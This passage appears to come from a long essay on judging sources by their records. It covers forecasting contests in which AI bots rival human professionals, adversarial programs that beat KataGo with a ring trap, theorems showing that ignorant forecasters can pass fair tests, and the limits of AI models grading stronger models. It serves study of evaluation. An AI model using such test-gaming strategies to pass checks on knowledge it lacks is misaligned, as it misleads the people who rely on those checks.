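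When many people use the same records to choose whom to listen to, an early run of luck can mislead all of them. Huang's *Track Records* demonstrates this with a computer simulation in which everyone's record is public and accurate.

The simulated scientists are trying to work out how often a coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, and each tosses the coin once per round. The program adds random noise to the way they update their beliefs, more for some than for others, so some are better at this. Each scientist then mixes her own conclusion with the average opinion of her informants. Some rely mostly on their own tosses, and others mostly on what they hear.

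The scientists choose their informants by track record. Each scientist's beliefs before a toss imply a probability of heads, which the program scores with a version of the Brier score. Her track record is her average score so far. The most selective scientists consult only the top 5% of the ranking, and the least selective consult the top half. They all toss the coin themselves, so none is a complete novice, but they choose informants much as a novice with access to perfect records might.

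Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked each other the same way but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. Averaged over 600 runs, the community that listened to its best performers was less accurate, and being consulted most was a much less reliable sign of a scientist's accuracy. This is a problem for an outsider who can't read the records and instead trusts whoever the scientists respect, as Goldman suggests novices sometimes can.

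After only a few tosses, the scientists at the top of the ranking are often just lucky, but everyone else is already moving towards their opinions. More tosses make the records more informative, but by then the scientists agree so closely that even a good record can't show who is more accurate. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two scientists estimate the figure at 70% and 72%. The one who is exactly right outscores the other by an average of only 0.0004 points per toss, and it would take roughly 8,000 tosses for that advantage to stand out clearly from chance.

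The community became much more accurate when the scientists ignored each other for the first 50 tosses and only then began to consult the best performers. Making half of the scientists choose their informants at random helped less, because they sometimes listened to poor performers. Huang prefers the delay but admits that it is often impractical, because some subjects offer few predictions to check, experiments are expensive, and scientists are under pressure to take account of what prominent colleagues think.

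The simulation is very simple, and Huang is careful about applying it to real science. She also discusses a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of those they have consulted. Communities in that model end up relying on their most reliable members. So the danger lies in everyone acting too early on the same records, rather than in using records at all. A judge comparing sources should also ask whether they have been listening to each other, because a source can earn a good record by copying.

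### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

All of these problems come up in a recent contest between people and AI. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs a competition called the Metaculus Cup three times a year. Each Cup lasts four months, with an average of four new questions a week. Astral Codex Ten puts the total at about fifty.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a particular ship. Those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs finished second and fifth, and humans finished third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

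Hindustan Times gives the finishing order but not the winning margin, and over about fifty questions only a large margin would mean much. In a Metaculus tournament in the spring, the best professional averaged 25.3 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9 to 31.7. The next ten forecasters, two of them bots, all had averages inside that interval, so even 99 questions left it unclear who was really the best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future post written during the Cup by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests.

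Other results also suggest that luck plays a large part. Only two humans and two AIs from the top ten of the spring Cup were in the top ten of the summer Cup in July. Preseen finished third in spring, but one of its bots was 40th in July. If the ten strongest entrants were equally good and half of them were bots, a bot would win about half the Cups.

A high rank can also reflect how few entrants competed seriously. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that placed 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, and also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Nearly all the forecasters it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

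A better comparison is Metaculus's separate series of tournaments between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', averaged over the questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, the same season in which a bot won the Cup. The professionals were still ahead, but by far too little to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from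 nine in the spring.

If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, it would take about 1,300 questions to distinguish a true one-point gap between the teams from no gap at all. At the Cup's pace of roughly 150 questions a year, that would take almost nine years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute could not statistically distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters. But it warned that it had last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024 and had relied on statistical extrapolation since then.

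Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company complains that the humans in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also points out that the forecasts of an earlier AI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If a bot copies the market, its record only shows how accurate the market is, and it won't help when the market is wrong. This is a serious objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't account for the Metaculus team results, where the professionals' forecasts were hidden and the gap still almost disappeared.

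Together, these results support the claim that the best bots are now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The Cup alone is weaker evidence for this, because it only ranked imperfect forecasters against each other on a few dozen questions.

### Questions that nobody can check yet

People usually test a source on questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, to decide whether to trust it on others. But a perfect record on checkable questions can't distinguish a source that is right about everything from one that is right about whatever people can check and unreliable about the rest. Both would answer every checkable question correctly, so the likelihood ratio for each correct answer is exactly 1, and even three million correct answers would not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

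A judge can look for a link between the two kinds of question by testing the source on questions that are progressively more like the ones that matter. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Researchers can therefore measure how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead, and a judge can extrapolate from this to somewhat longer periods, but should not extrapolate to fifty years.

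Skill at one kind of question doesn't always carry over, even to closely related kinds. A conditional forecast is about what will happen if something else happens first, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Causal questions are even harder to check, because if the Democrats win and the economy then does badly, nobody can rerun the election to see what would have happened otherwise.

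Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what the change causes. This would show how much worse an AI is at causal questions than at ordinary ones within the game. Applying the result to real economies requires assuming that the gap is about the same there, which is plausible, but again nobody has checked.

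On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system answered 1%, and Preseen's 2.2%. People in his own movement had put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. Alexander decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at, though he admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. He may well be right about their range, but anyone who sets the limits only after hearing an unwelcome answer can protect any belief this way. It's better to decide beforehand which kinds of question the record covers.

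### Beating a superhuman Go program

A good record can mislead if someone else chooses the questions, even when every result is easy to check. By 2022, for example, the program KataGo played the board game Go far better than any human. Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program played badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

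The first version of the attack, reported in 2022, beat the Go program KataGo through a technicality in the scoring rules, and some Go players objected that this wasn't a real defeat. A later version won on the board. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human players could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. It also worked against other strong Go programs.

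KataGo's record correctly showed that it was better than humans at the positions that come up in ordinary games. But the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, and an opponent looking for mistakes chooses them very differently. A program could lose one game in a million against ordinary opponents and almost every game against someone who knew its weakness. An observer could have watched thousands of ordinary games without suspecting the weakness.

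In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, tested three defences against the trick: training the program on examples of it, training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none reliably stopped newly trained attackers, most of which used another version of the same ring.

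## Whether an ignorant source can pass the test

The calculations so far assumed that a source that knew nothing would guess. But a source that knows how the judge will test it can choose its answers so as to pass. A source is uninformed if it lacks the knowledge it claims, whether it guesses or tailors its answers to the test. Economists and statisticians have shown that an uninformed source that claims to know probabilities can pass almost any reasonable test of its forecasts, but a short test can expose one that claims to know what will actually happen.

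### Well calibrated without knowing the weather

Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will be well calibrated in the long run, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters who don't know the true probabilities can also be well calibrated.

An uninformed forecaster who follows a fixed rule may fail badly. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows her rule. He makes it rain whenever she is about to announce a chance of rain below 50%, and keeps the day dry otherwise. It then rains every day she says 30%, and never on the days she says 60%.

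*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that she can escape by choosing her forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose each day's weather before he sees her random draw. With the right method, she will be well calibrated in the long run whatever he does, even if she knows no meteorology. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that the first version of the 1998 paper came out in 1991 and that journals kept rejecting it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

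Hart had found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker":

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds he uses whenever he leaves the weather to chance.
2. She could then work out each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over enough days, she would be well calibrated.
3. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, she has a reply that works.
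4. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, she therefore has a single strategy that works against all of them.

The last step is not valid in general. Every child has a mother, as Hart points out, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of all children. The minimax theorem makes the step valid for games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random.

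Hart also shows that the forecaster can keep the expected average gap between her forecasts and the actual frequencies to at most 1/N after N³ days. That is 1,000 days for a gap of ten percentage points, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for a gap of one point. The judge can't use this slowness to catch her, though, because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and rounded them might need about as long.

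A judge could make the test stricter by also checking calibration on selected days. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives the example of weather that repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated over all the days, and over the odd and even days separately. But it always rains on the day after two dry ones, so a check of only those days would expose the error. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that adding such checks doesn't solve the problem, because a single randomised forecasting method can eventually pass every check that a computer program could carry out.

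### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to all tests that meet two conditions. The test must reach a result after a finite number of days, based on the forecasts and what happened. A source that announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, must also pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 5%. For any such test, there is a random strategy that passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

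Suppose three horses are racing. The judge asks the source to name the horse least likely to win, and fails the source if that horse wins.

| The source names | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | pass | pass |
| B | pass | fail | pass |
| C | pass | pass | fail |

The least likely of three horses has at most a 1/3 chance of winning, so a source that knows the probabilities passes at least 2/3 of the time. An uninformed source has no single safe answer, since each row of the table contains a fail. But if it picks a horse by rolling a die, it has a 2/3 chance of passing whichever horse wins. With twenty horses, both figures rise to 95%.

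The general proof is much like Hart's, but it replaces the rainmaker with an imaginary opponent that game theorists call Nature. Nature chooses the probabilities of the outcomes, possibly by lottery. For example, it might toss a coin to decide whether A or B is certain to win. A source that knew about this lottery, but not its result, could truthfully announce that A and B each have a 50% chance, and a fair test would have to pass it with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The source therefore has a good reply to anything Nature might do, and a version of the minimax theorem implies that it has a single random strategy that is good against all of Nature's choices.

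This works because a lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. So whichever lottery Nature uses, there is a true forecast the source could announce, and the judge has promised to pass true forecasts.

Keeping the test secret by choosing it at random from a list doesn't help the judge. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test, so the theorem also applies to it.

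Sandroni's theorem allows an informed source to do better than an uninformed one in some cases. If someone has fixed the race so that A wins, an informed source is certain to pass, while the die-roller passes only 2/3 of the time. Across a hundred such races the difference would be obvious, and the judge might require ninety passes. But if the horses were evenly matched, even a fully informed source would pass only about 67 times. A judge who doesn't know how predictable the races are must either risk failing informed sources or set a standard that a die-roller can meet.

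The Brier score, which Foster and Hart recommend over calibration, has the same weakness. It is good for comparing forecasters but harder to use for passing or failing a single one. The lowest, and so best, long-run score possible on fair coin tosses without seeing the future is 0.25, so a judge who set the pass mark at 0.20 would fail a source that knew all about the coin. To set the mark properly, the judge would have to know beforehand how unpredictable the events were.

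The theorem also leaves open how hard the winning strategy is to find. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) note in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that these results prove such strategies exist without showing how to construct them. Calibration tests are easier to pass without knowledge, because mathematicians have published explicit procedures for passing them. A good calibration record is therefore some evidence of knowledge if the forecaster has no reason to play to the test, but very little if they do. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) add in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that a source that passes this way may keep giving forecasts far from the true probabilities.

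### Calling the winner

If the judge asks for the winner of the race instead of the least likely horse, every pass/fail result in the table reverses. A source that knows who will win always passes. A source that picks by rolling a die passes a third of the time, and its chance of naming ten winners in a row is 1 in 59,049. With fair coin tosses, an uninformed source has a 1/2ⁿ chance of calling n of them correctly, which is about one in a million for twenty tosses. Randomising can't improve this, because every sequence of calls is equally likely to be right.

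Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the judge to pass any source that gives the true forecast, whereas this judge promises to pass only a source that correctly says one particular outcome is certain. If Nature tosses a coin to decide whether A or B wins, the true forecast is 50% for each, but the judge may fail a source that says this because it hasn't claimed to know the winner. Sandroni's proof needs the source to have a safe reply to every lottery Nature might use to pick the outcome. The source no longer has one, because the permitted theories don't include mixtures of one another.

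This test also works for a source that makes some mistakes. A source that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will call at least 16 of 20 fair tosses correctly about 96% of the time, while a guesser will do so about 0.6% of the time. A source could also claim that its Brier score will be below 0.05. A judge can check this fairly quickly too, because no uninformed source can expect to score below 0.25 on fair tosses. For both tests, the judge needs to know that the questions are hard to guess, as Croesus did when he chose the tortoise.

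However, this test also fails sources that do know probabilities. A god with the limited omniscience that Geach described, who knows present tendencies but not the future, would do no better than a guesser at calling fair coin tosses. A judge should therefore have the source say beforehand whether it claims to know outcomes or only probabilities. If it claims to know outcomes but gives probabilities once the test begins, it has replaced a claim that twenty coin tosses could refute with one that is much harder to test.

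### Assuming more, or waiting for ever

A judge who wants to test knowledge of probabilities has to give up one of the theorem's assumptions, for example by restricting which theories the source may announce. Suppose the judge knows that a coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, and the source claims to know it. The source must state that probability before the first toss and can't change it later. After 1,000 tosses, the judge passes the source if the share of heads is within 3.1 percentage points of the stated probability. A source that knows the probability passes at least about 95% of the time. A source that picks one at random usually has only about a 6% chance of passing.

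The restriction must exclude mixtures, and this can rule out sensible theories. Suppose someone draws the coin from a bag of coins with different biases, and the source claims to know only what is in the bag. It may then say 50% for the first toss and adjust its forecasts as it sees the results. If every bias were equally common in the bag, the right forecast after seven heads in ten tosses would be 67%. An uninformed source can adjust its forecasts too, and Sandroni and Shmaya prove that, in this setting, it can again pass any finite test that is fair to informed sources. They also construct a test that an uninformed source can't pass, but the judge needs an infinite sequence of tosses, even though a long finite sequence lets the judge estimate the bias as precisely as they like.

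Foster and Vohra's survey describes a less severe restriction by Al-Najjar and colleagues. The judge assumes that events follow patterns a forecaster can learn from data, and that this learning eventually ends. The source has to name a date by which it will know enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies. An informed source can pass this test, but an uninformed one can't be sure it will. If the assumption is wrong, though, the judge may fail a source that knows the truth.

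Shmaya showed in 2008 that an uninformed source can pass even a test that runs forever if the judge looks only at the source's forecasts and what happened. The only exceptions are tests whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, a disputed principle of set theory. The judge also needs to know what the source would have forecast if events had gone differently.

Olszewski and Sandroni use this extra information to construct a test that a source can't pass on every sequence by announcing a theory at random. Any such method is certain to fail on a set of sequences that is "large" in the sense used in topology. But a set can be large in this sense and still be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that for any finite list of probability laws that might govern the events, an uninformed source can make itself almost certain to pass under all of them. Some versions of the test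 reject uninformed sources in finite time, but according to Foster and Vohra, the wait can be extremely long.

A judge can also rely on the source's limited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test in which the judge reads a sequence of zeros and ones as a large number followed by its factors. The judge can easily check the factors by multiplying them, and fails any source that didn't give the correct factors a high probability before they appeared. A source that knows how the sequence arises can pass, but an uninformed one would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers.

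This shows that an ignorant source can need far more computation to pass the test than the judge needs to run it. But the result assumes, without proof, that factoring is hard, and a source with enough computing power could still pass without knowing where the sequence came from. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a forecaster passes a test vastly simpler than itself. This is a problem for a judge assessing a source that claims to know everything, because such a source may well be much more complicated than any test the judge can run.

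### Comparing two sources

Comparing sources is often more practical, because an uninformed source may not know what its rival will say. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. The other says 50% every day and also passes the calibration test.

Feinberg and Stewart proposed a test in 2008 that can tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. It checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If it always rains on the days when one forecaster says 100% and another says 50%, the second one fails. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities will pass whatever the others say, because their forecasts contain no information about the weather that hers lack.

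Al-Najjar and Weinstein, also in 2008, tested two sources against each other using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one source gave to the whole record of outcomes divided by the probability the other gave to it. They assumed that one source knows the true probabilities and the other is uninformed. Within a fixed number of days, very likely, either the test has picked the informed source or the uninformed one has been making nearly the same forecasts. In the second case, choosing the wrong source would have made little difference so far.

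Both results assume that an informed source is present. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) shows what happens without one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. Each wet day multiplies the ratio in favour of the first forecaster by 6, and each dry day multiplies it by 4/9. After five wet days and five dry ones, the ratio is about 135 to 1 in her favour, even though the true probability is 50%. A judge could easily mistake this for strong evidence that she knows the probabilities.

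Two sources that know nothing can also pass more demanding comparisons, which are meant to select a source only if it knows the truth. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that each source can produce forecasts that pass without coordinating with the other. If a source knows how its rival makes forecasts, the comparison is just another test with known rules, so Sandroni's theorem applies again.

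A judge must sometimes decline to choose between sources. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that a test must sometimes be inconclusive if it never ranks the wrong source above one with the true probabilities. This happens when the sources' forecasts differ too little over time for any record to separate them completely.

### Offering a contract

Instead of testing the source, the judge can see whether it is willing to bet. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) studies a simple contract in which the judge pays the source a fee, the source names the outcome it considers least likely, and the source pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. The judge wants every expert to accept the contract and charlatans to refuse it.

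If experts can't learn anything new after signing, no contract can attract every expert without also attracting every charlatan. An expert who is unsure which of several theories is right may have exactly the same beliefs about the outcome as a charlatan, and would then find the same contracts attractive.

Whitmeyer and Zhang get around this by defining expertise as the ability to find things out. In their example, one theory gives an outcome a 75% chance and another gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct theory three times out of four. To add made-up figures, suppose the fee is $45, the penalty is $100 and the study costs $5. A charlatan who finds both theories equally plausible has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $5 and refuses. An expert with the same beliefs runs the study and bets on the outcome it makes more likely. Her chance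 of paying the penalty falls to 37.5%, so she expects to make $2.50.

But a charlatan who is 90% sure of one theory thinks he has only a 30% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to make $15 and signs. The contract turns away only charlatans who are unsure of themselves. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to experts can deter every charlatan, whatever he believes. The judge must also know roughly how much an expert could learn, and at what cost, to set the fee and penalty.

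*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) screens sources by making them compete. Each source receives an amount based on how far its Brier score beats its rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed source expects to earn at least the bonus, because it can announce the true probabilities and no rival can expect a better score than that. An uninformed source that thinks its rival may be informed faces an expected loss in the worst case, so it refuses to take part. This works even if there is only one event to forecast.

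The result depends heavily on Barreras and Riascos's assumption that an uninformed source judges the contract entirely by its worst case, which few bold impostors would do. If two uninformed sources agree to make identical forecasts, they both collect the bonus every time. All these contracts also work only if the source cares about the payment.

The judge may not need to identify uninformed sources. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Pęski (2011) observe that most of this research doesn't specify how the judge benefits from learning whether a source is informed. Echenique and Shmaya had earlier designed a rule for deciding when to replace one's own theory with a source's. The rule keeps the judge's theory if it is true, and switching never leaves the judge worse off than not switching. The rule might accept an uninformed source, but this wouldn't harm the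 judge.

### Judging decisions when nobody sees the alternative

In all these tests, the judge sees whether each forecast came true. Advice is harder to test, because nobody sees what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government that repeatedly chooses between options and an opposition that says what it would have chosen. One of them knows everything the other knows, plus something useful. The public sees both choices, but only the result of the government's choice.

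If the two sides choose at the same time, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the government gains points equal to the value of the result when both sides choose the same option, and loses that many when they differ. The government therefore tries to match the opposition's choice, while the opposition tries to avoid a match. If both sides know the same things, each can hold the other to an average of zero. A side that knows more about what the options are worth can use that knowledge to win.

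But both sides now care about the score, not the country. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. The opposition wants to avoid a match worth 9, and the government has to be unpredictable. Under this rule, the government chooses the better option only 10% of the time. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the benefit the government could have achieved by choosing as well as it could, and tossing a coin would already guarantee half.

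In politics, the opposition usually responds after the government has decided. Babichenko shows that no scoring rule can then reliably identify the better-informed side. A scoring rule can do so when the adviser speaks first and the choice is between a risky project and a safe alternative of known value. If the government goes ahead with the project, the public can judge the adviser's recommendation by the result. If the government speaks first and rejects the project, the adviser may know that it would have succeeded but cannot prove it.

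## Using one's own fallible answers as the key

Forecasts eventually come true or fail, but there may never be a public result that shows whether a source has correctly translated a damaged inscription or explained why a bridge design is unsafe. Even when a result will come, the judge may have to decide before it does. She often has her own opinion on such questions, so she can answer a hundred of them herself, put the same ones to the source, and count how often they agree. Her answers then serve as an answer key that may contain errors. Like a teacher marking an exam from memory, she may mark a correct answer wrong when the source knows more than she does.

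### Independent and nested errors

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of a large set of yes-or-no questions and wants to compare two sources. One is right 85% of the time and the other 95%, but she doesn't know this. Her result depends on how their errors relate to hers.

Errors are independent if one party's being wrong on a question tells nothing about whether the other is. On a yes-or-no question, two parties agree when both are right or both are wrong, so her agreement with each source is

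weaker source: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

stronger source: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

The source that agrees with her more is the better one. Her mistakes just shrink a ten-point gap in accuracy to a six-point gap in agreement. If the sources' errors are also independent of each other, it typically takes about 70 questions to distinguish the gap from chance with a perfect key, and about 190 with hers. A judge who was right only 55% of the time would need about 7,000. If she knows that her own accuracy is 80%, she can estimate a source's accuracy by subtracting 0.2 from its rate of agreement with her and dividing by 0.6. This gives 95% for the stronger source, far above her own accuracy.

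Suppose the errors are nested, so that each source is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions she gets wrong. In every hundred questions, she gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The weaker source agrees with her on those 80 and shares 15 of her mistakes, so she gives it 95 marks. The stronger source also agrees with her on the 80 but shares only five of her mistakes, so she gives it 85. Each source loses a mark for every mistake of hers that it avoids, so she ranks the weaker source above the stronger one.

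| Source's accuracy | Agreement if errors are independent | Agreement if errors are nested |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% |
| 85% | 71% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The last row is the same in both columns because an omniscient source disagrees with the judge only where she is wrong. If she knows she is right 80% of the time, agreement well above or below 80% refutes a claim to omniscience. But agreement of exactly 80% proves little, because a source that is right only 70% of the time can reach it by sharing three-quarters of her mistakes.

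Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the reversal is general. If several sources are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, marking them with her answers exactly reverses their true ranking. Real errors rarely fit this pattern perfectly, but they often tend toward it. Dorner and colleagues cite Mania and Sra (2020), who found that when one program classifies real data better than another, it is mostly right wherever the other is right. People's errors probably follow a similar pattern, since some questions are hard for nearly everyone.

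The reversal is milder when questions have many possible answers, because the judge and a source can both be wrong but give different answers. If they never gave the same wrong answer, every source with nested errors would agree with the judge on exactly 80% of questions, and she couldn't rank the sources.

Dorner and colleagues tested this on real models with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model that got 79% right, as the key for grading the ten leading models of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

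Knowing that a judge usually marks correctly helps surprisingly little in ranking sources. MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, uses AI judges whose verdicts match those of experts about 85% of the time. The other 15% of verdicts could raise one source's score by 15 points and lower another's by as much, so only sources whose true scores differ by more than 30 points are certain to come out in the right order. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their order would require a judge that is right more than 99% of the time.

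### Buying some correct answers

The judge can do better if she can get the correct answers to a few of the questions, for example by paying an expert. Suppose she marks 10,000 of a source's answers with her own key, and the source scores 77%. She then marks another 100 answers, chosen at random, and has an expert mark them too. On these, the source scores 78% by her key and 94% by the expert's. Her key gave a score 16 points too low, so she adds 16 points to the 77% and estimates that the source is right 93% of the time.

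Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works for nested errors as well as independent ones, because the judge measures the bias in her key instead of making assumptions about it. But she has measured it on only 100 questions, and a different 100 might have given a correction of 12 or 20 points. Marking another million answers with her own key would not make the correction more precise.

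How much her own marks help depends on ρ, the correlation between her marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, at best, using her marks is like multiplying the number of expert-marked answers by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds for any unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. Their main theorem shows that if the judge's marks are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the source's answers are, ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most two. A judge who would otherwise need 1,000 expert-marked answers still needs at least 500, however many she marks herself.

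A good source makes few mistakes, and the judge's own mistakes far outnumber them. In the example with independent errors, she disagrees with the stronger source on 23 questions in every hundred. The source is wrong on four of these and she is wrong on 19. Her marks therefore give little information about the source's mistakes, and adding them to 1,000 expert-marked answers is only as useful as having about 1,100 expert-marked answers. With nested errors, the equivalent is about 1,009. A judge's marks can come close to doubling the value of the expert-marked answers if she catches nearly every mistake the source makes and wrongly rejects about as many correct answers, in a test where both kinds of error are rare.

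The theorem assumes that marking an answer is about as hard as producing one, and that the judge chooses at random which answers the expert will mark. The limit also loosens as the judge improves. A judge who makes half as many mistakes as the source could cut the expert's work to as little as a quarter. A good judge is obviously useful for marking a weak source. The result matters because it covers a judge weaker than the source, which is the usual case when a source claims to know far more than the judge.

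Dorner and colleagues also calculated the greatest possible savings for AI judges from 2023 and 2024, on MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong marks, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was far worse than they were. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little, but the multiplier was still below two when it judged Claude 3.5, the stronger model. Although these models are long out of date, the theorem still applies because it depends only on whether the judge or the model it marks is more accurate. A newer judge faces the same limit whenever it marks a model better than itself.

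In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a method that the theorem doesn't cover, because it accepts a little bias. From the expert-marked answers, they work out plausible ranges for how often the judge catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm, and they rule out any explanation of the data that falls outside these ranges. The resulting estimates may be slightly off on average, but they vary less. A version that also sorts answers by the judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best competing method, with the largest gains where experts had marked few answers. An ordinary unbiased method would need about 43% more expert-marked answers to get the same improvement, so the saving is useful, though experts still have to mark many answers.

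### Working out accuracy from agreement alone

A judge who can't get any correct answers may still be able to measure a source's accuracy if she can compare its answers with those of two other parties, one of whom can be the judge herself.

Suppose A, B and C answer the same yes-or-no questions. Their errors are independent, and each is as likely to be wrong when the answer is yes as when it is no. A and B agree on 62% of the questions, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 77%. Define a party's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a guesser has an edge of 0 and an omniscient source has an edge of 1. Some algebra shows that for any two of them

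edge of one × edge of the other = 2 × agreement − 1

The three agreement rates therefore give three equations:

A × B = 0.24

A × C = 0.36

B × C = 0.54

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.16, so A's edge is 0.4. B's edge must then be 0.6 and C's 0.9. These edges mean that A is right 70% of the time, B 80% and C 95%.

If B is the judge, she has learned how accurate she and her weaker friend A are, and that C is much more accurate than either, without anyone looking up a correct answer. She only has to assume that at least one of the three does better than guessing, because accuracies of 30%, 20% and 5% would produce exactly the same rates of agreement.

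The method works only if the errors are independent. Suppose A and B went to the same school and picked up some of the same false beliefs, so that both are wrong on 12.5% of the questions instead of 6%. Their accuracies haven't changed, but they now agree on 75% of the questions. C's agreement with each of them is the same as before. The calculation now gives estimated accuracies of 79% for A, 93% for B and 81% for C. The judge, B, would conclude that she was far more accurate than C, even though C makes only a quarter as many mistakes as she does.

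She couldn't detect shared errors from the three agreement rates, because some set of accuracies fits them perfectly. A fourth party would help, because four parties have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, and the six rates will usually be inconsistent if only some of the parties share errors. But if all the parties learned the same false date from the same encyclopedia, they will agree on it just as they would if it were correct, no matter how many parties she adds.

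### Whether a copied opinion is evidence

In a simpler version of this problem, one expert tells a novice that a claim is true, and a second expert who isn't independent of the first agrees. Philosophers have argued over whether the second opinion gives the novice any more reason to believe the claim.

Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement often adds no evidence. Once a novice has taken account of the first expert's opinion, the second's agreement is further evidence only if it is more likely when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the novice's odds don't change. The ratio is still 1 if the follower repeats only 80% of what the guru says, as long as he repeats true and false claims at the same rate. For the same reason, hearing a rumour from four people who all repeat it uncritically is no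 better than hearing it from one.

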